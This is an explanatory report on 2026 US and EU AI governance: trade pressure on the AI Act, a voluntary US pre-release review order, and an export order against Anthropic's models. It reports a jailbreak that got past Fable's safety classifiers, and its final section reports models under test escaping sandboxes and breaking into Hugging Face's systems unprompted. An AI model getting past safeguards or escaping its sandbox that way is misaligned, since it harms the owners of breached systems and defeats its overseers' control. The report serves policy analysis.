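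After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's broadest tariffs in February 2026, the administration turned to other trade laws, including Section 301. In April, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a House committee that possible Section 301 actions over foreign digital rules were "in draft" and that he wanted to see "outcomes" from the EU, Australia and South Korea, according to The Korea Times (2026). He also said that his government was talking to the Commission about the Digital Markets Act (DMA) "really for the first time ever". That remark appears in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), in which the Washington think tank ITIF explores a trade case against the DMA.

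In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress urged him on 21 July to investigate the Digital Services Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act (DMA).

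Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaches of the DMA in its search engine and app store, according to Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal. On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, to begin "immediately", and promised that the EU's penalties against Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google would be "entirely reversed", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The EU published the omnibus in its official journal on the same day.

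American officials returned to AI at the G20 innovation summit in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, around the start of September, urging other countries to avoid Europe's approach. Kratsios asked Elon Musk what foreign governments should and should not do, and Musk replied that new technology should be "default legal" but is generally "default illegal" in the EU.

Musk's description does not fit the AI Act's rules on models. A provider can release a model without a licence, and Musk's own company had signed the Code's safety chapter. The description fits the high-risk rules a little better, because some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale, but the omnibus had just postponed those rules.

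Virkkunen, who was also at the summit, told Axios that the difference between the two sides was not "so like black and white". She argued that Americans often reach similar safeguards through court cases, and that the EU was working on its own framework for testing models before release. She also said the EU needed to make its rules "easier, simpler, faster", which is how the Commission had been promoting the omnibus within the EU.

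Trade threats continued into the autumn. On 25 November Greer's office proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, with a rate of up to 15% for the EU that could rise to 20% if the office judges European commitments unsatisfactory, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The office cited excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules, as the reason. An investigation into "digital discrimination" had yet to begin, four months after Trump promised to start one immediately, according to a Politico report summarised in Chapman's *'Tide is turning'*.

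### Whether Washington forced the delay

The case for American influence rests mainly on timing. The Commission rejected a pause in July 2025, agreed to the joint trade statement in August and proposed a delay in November. Washington had also raised concerns about the AI Act's effects on cross-border innovation and AI training, according to media reports cited by TRT World. Commission officials worried about tariffs had good reason to welcome a change that might please the White House, and to keep that motive private.

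But the omnibus did not closely match Washington's demands. The administration's most specific complaint about the AI Act concerned the Code of Practice for GPAI models, and the omnibus left the Code in place and gave the AI Office more powers. The administration's tariff threats were mostly about platform fines and digital taxes, and the Commission still fined Google in July 2026. The companies that gain most from the delay include European employers, banks and manufacturers, whose lobbyists had asked for it. The standards would have been late even without American pressure.

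Outsiders cannot rule out that American trade pressure made the Commission more eager to act, or quicker. It is much harder to argue that the delay would not have happened without that pressure. If the Commission did make a concession to Washington in November 2025, it was a very small one, since Trump threatened new tariffs on the day the omnibus was published.

American pressure could matter more in enforcement of the GPAI rules, because the Commission can decide by itself whether to fine a developer, and the Google case shows how Trump might respond. But after the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections, diplomats and lawmakers told Politico that many EU governments had become less wary of a clash with the United States. One EU diplomat said of the Americans: "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" Macron and other leaders were pushing for an EU-wide digital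 levy on companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon, though Ireland and Malta opposed it.

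## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review before release

In February 2026 Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that policy built around "speculative risks" would do harm. American developers then showed that their models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and on 2 June Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

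### Models that find software flaws

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Because attackers can use such flaws to break in, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, which could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

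By 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos and Chinese developers were racing to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). OpenAI had also announced GPT-5.5-Cyber. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier. The label barred defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. White House staff were now drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the label.

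Some testing was already under way. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the government's testing centre early access to their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the June order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before deployment. That description overlooks the earlier agreements. The administration had also named cybersecurity as a "demonstrable" risk when it created CAISI in 2025. The order was therefore less of a reversal than it seemed, but it brought the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, into decisions about how companies release their products.

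### The signing Trump called off

Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the order would have made review mandatory. Some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA decides whether new drugs may be sold in the US. By May the draft made review voluntary and ruled out licensing, but it gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days.

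Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called off the signing, saying that he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. He had reportedly just heard from technology leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Axios added that he had never really wanted to regulate AI.

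The main dispute was over the length of the review. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the signed order with an earlier version by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

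The executives had a reasonable objection to 90 days. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos within weeks, so a company that voluntarily held a model back for three months could have lost its whole advantage to a rival that did not. But a shorter window gives testers less time to find out what a new model can do. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national-security officials and its opponents of regulation. Thirty days is much closer to what industry wanted than to the draft.

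### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up about three pages in the Federal Register. Section 2 deals mostly with defending government networks, and Section 3 sets up the review of models.

Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting others, including Kratsios. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's score.

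The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *New AI Executive Order* that the NSA's benchmark could replace the computation thresholds the government had previously relied on. A test of hacking ability is a better guide to the danger of hacking, because a small model that specialises in breaking into networks could qualify while a huge one with no such ability would not. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check where the NSA has set its threshold or whether it applies the same one to every company, whereas anyone can read the AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations and argue that it is too low.

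The benchmark also covers only one kind of harm. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen, or that evaded its operators' control, would not become a covered model for that reason.

A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer then works with the government to choose those partners. The 30-day period is counted back from the date the first outside organisations get the model, which is earlier than the public release date that press accounts often use.

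Trusted partners get early access for the same reason that Anthropic limited Mythos. If hospitals, banks and utilities are the first to get a powerful tool for finding software flaws, they can repair their systems before criminals get it. The order in effect made Anthropic's staged release a model for the industry, but it contains no criteria for choosing the partners. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that this kind of government involvement could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made that a reasonable concern.

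The order also required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. When many companies use AI models to search the same widely used software for flaws, they find the same ones repeatedly and can overwhelm the people who have to fix them. The clearinghouse would coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches come first. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, but did not disclose which companies were participating or on what terms.

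The clearinghouse soon ran into practical trouble. Companies that share information through it rely on legal protections in a 2015 law that was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official admitted that without renewal the effort was "fundamentally challenged", according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power. By September officials were using VINCE, an existing platform for reporting software flaws, instead of the broader system they had described in July, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that the administration had cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is supposed to help run the scheme.

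The last provision of Section 3 specifies that the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order's only coercive provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order gave CAISI only a small role, although the centre had the government's longest experience of testing these models. It mentions CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only as a channel for consulting the Commerce Secretary. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Budd (2026) supported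 the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible. He noted that its published tests of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House said the agencies finished the framework on schedule. Officials presented it to companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. The order had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day.

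Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. One told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Based on their accounts, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models that are among the most advanced and could endanger national security, but does not clearly define how advanced a model must be. During the 30-day review, the developer's employees would have restricted access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment that logs every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

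The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious omission if the aim is to give defenders a head start, and the EU makes no such exception for models with systemic risk. One practical reason to exclude them is that a review based on controlled access and selected partners does not suit a model that its maker intends to give away. But the government could still test an open model before its maker publishes the weights. Officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

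Critics from different camps objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the country could not have secret, voluntary rules for such important technology. *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually opposes AI regulation, told Semafor the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. In September, more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the document. Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

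Smaller companies also had a commercial complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left them and open-source developers out of the briefings, and that the letter's signatories argued this entrenches the largest labs. In Paris, Vance had made much the same accusation against safety rules. Few small firms can build a frontier model, which limits the harm. But a start-up with a closed model that is unusually good at hacking would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms it had never seen.

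Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, because a published test would show developers how to score just below the threshold. It is harder to justify for the rest of the review process, because the order classifies only the benchmarking, as Protect Democracy argued in court, and companies could hardly game a description of who reviews a model and how the government approves partners.

### Whether the government has released or used it

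Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the group and the government reached an agreement over the request, but the government still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and would withhold all of them.

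The government did have to provide an index of the records it withheld, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. One record is the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government argues in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is difficult to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified documents. Another record is a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after the abandoned signing. The government cites this draft as its record of the scheme's legal basis.

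The other 28 records are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They are the best public evidence that the scheme is operating. According to the index, the partners came from confidential customer lists that the government had received, so companies probably proposed their own customers and officials approved them. The messages began five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was evidently approving partners before it had written down the rules.

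Companies have disclosed some of their cooperation with the government. In late June OpenAI limited its forthcoming models to trusted partners at the government's request, and it released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. On 21 July Google said that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the start of September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither the companies nor the government has to disclose the results, or even whether a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever led a developer to change a model.

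### The case for cooperation and its gaps

The administration defends the voluntary scheme by arguing that the United States leads in AI because its industry is talented and because the government refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", in the order's words. It also argues that working closely with companies gets the most secure technology into use as quickly as defenders need it. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Anthropic also praised the order, despite its quarrel with the Pentagon.

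There is also a good legal argument for voluntary review. Congress had passed no law requiring developers to submit their models, so a compulsory review would probably have been challenged in court. The administration asked instead, and several leading developers were taking part within weeks. The EU's AI Office has a law behind it, but it gained the power to demand access to models only in August.

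The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress published on 9 July, is more doubtful. It identifies an apparent move from AI safety under Biden's order, such as building human values into AI systems, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. That is broadly right but slightly overstated, because the review is mainly concerned with what people could do with a dangerous model, which Biden's order also covered. The concern that a model might act against its operators has largely disappeared. A presidential memorandum of 5 June partly preserves it by requiring the AI systems that national-security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", but the memorandum does not cover what companies sell to everyone else.

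The Service also warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. None of the leading American closed-model companies seems to have declined so far. The criteria have proved too narrow, at least for open models and for dangers other than hacking. Outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews are long enough while the results are secret. The Service also pointed out that collecting sensitive details about models and software flaws in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers.

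The order also contains no procedure for a model that does badly in the review. Officials can advise the developer to delay release or add safeguards, but the review gives them no power to require either. In a strategy paper published on the day of the signing, OpenAI called for a binding law under which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder suspected commercial motives alongside sincere ones, since compulsory testing favours rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, has proposed a compulsory NSA review with penalties.

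### One launch under both systems

Northlight is a fictional Californian company with a turnover of €4 billion. It has signed the Code of Practice and is building a closed general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. On 4 January 2027 it learns that training will exceed 10^25 operations. It plans to give the model to a few American banks and utilities on 1 June and launch it publicly in the United States and the EU on 1 July. The table leaves out American state law and the unpublished terms of the August framework.

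| When | What Northlight must do for the EU | What it may do for the US government | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 January | Notify the Commission that the model will cross the threshold | – | Fine of up to €120 million (3% of turnover) |
| Before May | – | Ask whether the model is a covered frontier model | No penalty under the order |
| 2 May to 1 June | – | Give officials access for up to 30 days and agree on the trusted partners | No penalty; Northlight chooses its own early customers |
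| By 1 July | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it, appoint an EU representative and send the AI Office a model report | – | Fine; the Commission can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal |
| After 1 July | Report serious incidents, with the first report due in 2 to 15 days | – | Fine |

The European duties start almost six months before the launch and continue after it. They cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. The American review lasts at most a month and concerns hacking. If Northlight published the model's weights instead, it would reportedly fall outside the American framework, but it would still have to meet the EU duties in the table.

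The American scheme goes further in one respect, though. If Northlight volunteers, government testers can use the model before any customer does and test it using what the NSA knows about how attackers work. The AI Office normally receives Northlight's report on its own tests, and must open a formal evaluation to demand the model itself. When the danger is a model that breaks into networks, a well-run American review might find problems that the European paperwork would miss.

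Northlight's lawyers would probably advise it to take part in the voluntary review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, so a company that ignored the review could not assume the government would leave it alone. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), thought taking part could reduce the risk of disruption but was "clearly no guarantee against government intervention".

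## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

Trump's order of 2 June did not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Washington had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

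### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic added classifiers to it. These smaller AI systems look for dangerous requests, such as those about hacking, and pass them to an older, weaker model.

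Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and that nobody had objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

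Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to the source at the company, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

In the letter, Lutnick required a licence for access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located" until further notice and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered allied governments and some of Anthropic's own staff in California, whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

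### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave one general reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter did not describe the finding that had prompted it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the problem because he did not think the risk was serious. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico interview in which a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

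*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and denied refusing to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

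Anthropic's own statements help explain the government's alarm. The company had kept its April model from the public because of the danger, and it says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If only filters keep that ability from the public, officials have good reason to act quickly when they hear that one has failed. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

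Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's jailbreak technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, since it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. But Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought that the response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

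Unnamed administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had opened the model's full hacking abilities. It would have been reasonable to ask for a pause of a day or two while experts checked the report, but an 18-day restriction is harder to justify on the public evidence.

Some observers suspected that a grudge motivated the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

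### An export rule for a model that never left the country

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to a company to tell it that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter the way they review licence applications, and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

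The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

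Neither ground clearly covers what Anthropic sells. Customers abroad send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the ban covered the whole world.

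Commerce's best argument is probably that users can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a weakness in this argument. Showing a program's human-readable source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but handing over the compiled version does not, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, mainly for the weights and for answers that would help an attacker. He thought its authority to ban all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

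No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned.

The government may have chosen a poorly suited law because it had no better one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that officials used export controls to try to block Fable for everyone, including Americans. Congress had passed no law that let the executive branch recall a dangerous model at home, and the administration had not wanted one. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule on chips and model weights, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

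### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable remained blocked. Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos before the order, and that Amodei's hands-off role in the negotiations reduced friction.

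Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to three conditions:

- to look for security risks and deal with them proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

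Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Much of this expanded existing work, as Anthropic and CAISI had cooperated on such tests for nearly two years.

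The export order still made the review scheme of 2 June less voluntary in practice, because a company deciding whether to take part now has to consider a possible worldwide ban. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies were now aware that his bureau could restrict their models if they bypassed the scheme. His statement did not contradict the text of Trump's order, since his power comes from a different law.

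### How the European power differs

The Commission has never made a frontier developer switch off a model under the AI Act, and it did not have the power to do so in June 2026. The powers it gained that August work differently from Lutnick's.

| | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | The Commission's powers over GPAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep a technology from foreign military intelligence | Reduce systemic risks in the EU |
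| Duties known in advance | None for access to a model in the cloud | Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act |
| Companies covered | One | Every provider with a GPAI model on the EU market |
| Customers who can lose access | Foreigners anywhere, including those in the US | Customers in the EU |
| Company's chance to respond | Can apply for a licence after the letter takes effect | Sees preliminary findings and can reply before a fine |
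| Maximum penalty | Criminal prosecution and civil penalties | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A provider can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, whereas five US senators were still asking in August what notice an American company could expect and what chance it would have to rebut or appeal.

If European officials heard of a jailbreak in a model whose developer had signed the Code of Practice, they could compare the finding with the reasoning in the company's model report. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, set no standard for judging Fable.

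The EU's safeguards have a gap, however. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, but not before it can order one to withdraw a model. The Commission might therefore act on weak evidence too if it were in a hurry.

The American response was also much faster. Commerce acted within a day of Amazon's call, while the EU's regulator must consult a board of 27 governments before evaluating a model. That would probably have been too slow if the jailbreak had really given the public a powerful hacking tool, but outsiders had no way to check whether the danger justified Commerce's speed.

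### Europe cut off

European customers lost access to both models overnight. Days earlier, Anthropic had been in talks to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission then had to discuss access with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one.

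Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The complaint was fair. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary published by the privacy association IAPP, points out that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat and did not address American cybercriminals. Export law is meant for foreign threats, and American police can arrest American hackers, but neither fact explains why the government treated a British hospital like a hostile intelligence service.

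European politicians saw the shutdown as a warning about depending on foreign technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* said the shutdown had made the "kill switch" real, and noted that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order by Trump. Other politicians wanted more support for Mistral. Lagodinsky, the German Green who had criticised the AI Act's delay, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain. At the G7 summit in mid-June, von der Leyen proposed an alliance on AI.

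The Commission had already published a technological sovereignty package on 3 June. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, with an estimated €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade in chips, cloud services and AI. The Commission has not settled who will pay. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its buy-European rules under pressure from Washington.

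Even if all the money arrives, it comes to about $49 billion a year across the whole industry. AI Frontiers notes that Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, yet its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, therefore recommended smaller, more efficient models instead of a race. AI Frontiers suggested that Europe also host data centres for American developers, because a company that needs European computing power is harder to cut off.

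The immediate damage was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. But the episode gave a new argument to Europeans who thought their governments regulated AI too heavily without building enough of their own. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain's approach for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity.

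### Objections in the United States

On the day of the order, Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But it also believes the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power days before.

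*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives, whose industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign, told Politico that his ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint had some basis, because Biden's order had only required companies to report their test results. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who contributed to the AI Action Plan, told Axios that the export order undercut the administration's programme for selling American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Foreign buyers have less reason to build on a model that Washington may withdraw without notice.

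The five senators, all Democrats, made a similar argument about China in a 3 August letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026). They wrote that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available "will plan around that uncertainty", and that many Chinese models are cheap and easy to deploy. As evidence, they noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer had roughly doubled after the order.

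A jump in a share price reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure what customers did. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown research centre CSET said that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheaper and easier to adapt. He agreed that the administration's unpredictability made things worse, but warned that China was unpredictable too and that its officials might block foreign access to China's best models.

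Like Anthropic, the senators asked for a public framework set by Congress. But when Keith Self, a Texas Republican, questioned the approach of Kessler's agency at the July hearing, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

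## The July 2026 test escapes and the response on each side

The June export order responded to fears about what foreign spies might do with an American model, but the incidents disclosed in July 2026 involved a different danger. OpenAI reported that models it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. By late August the Commission had used its new powers over developers for the first time, but lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers a model under test. American authorities also opened inquiries, but they had no federal safety rules to apply.

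### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no access to the open internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses on its public products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family of models released on 9 July, and a more capable research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release.

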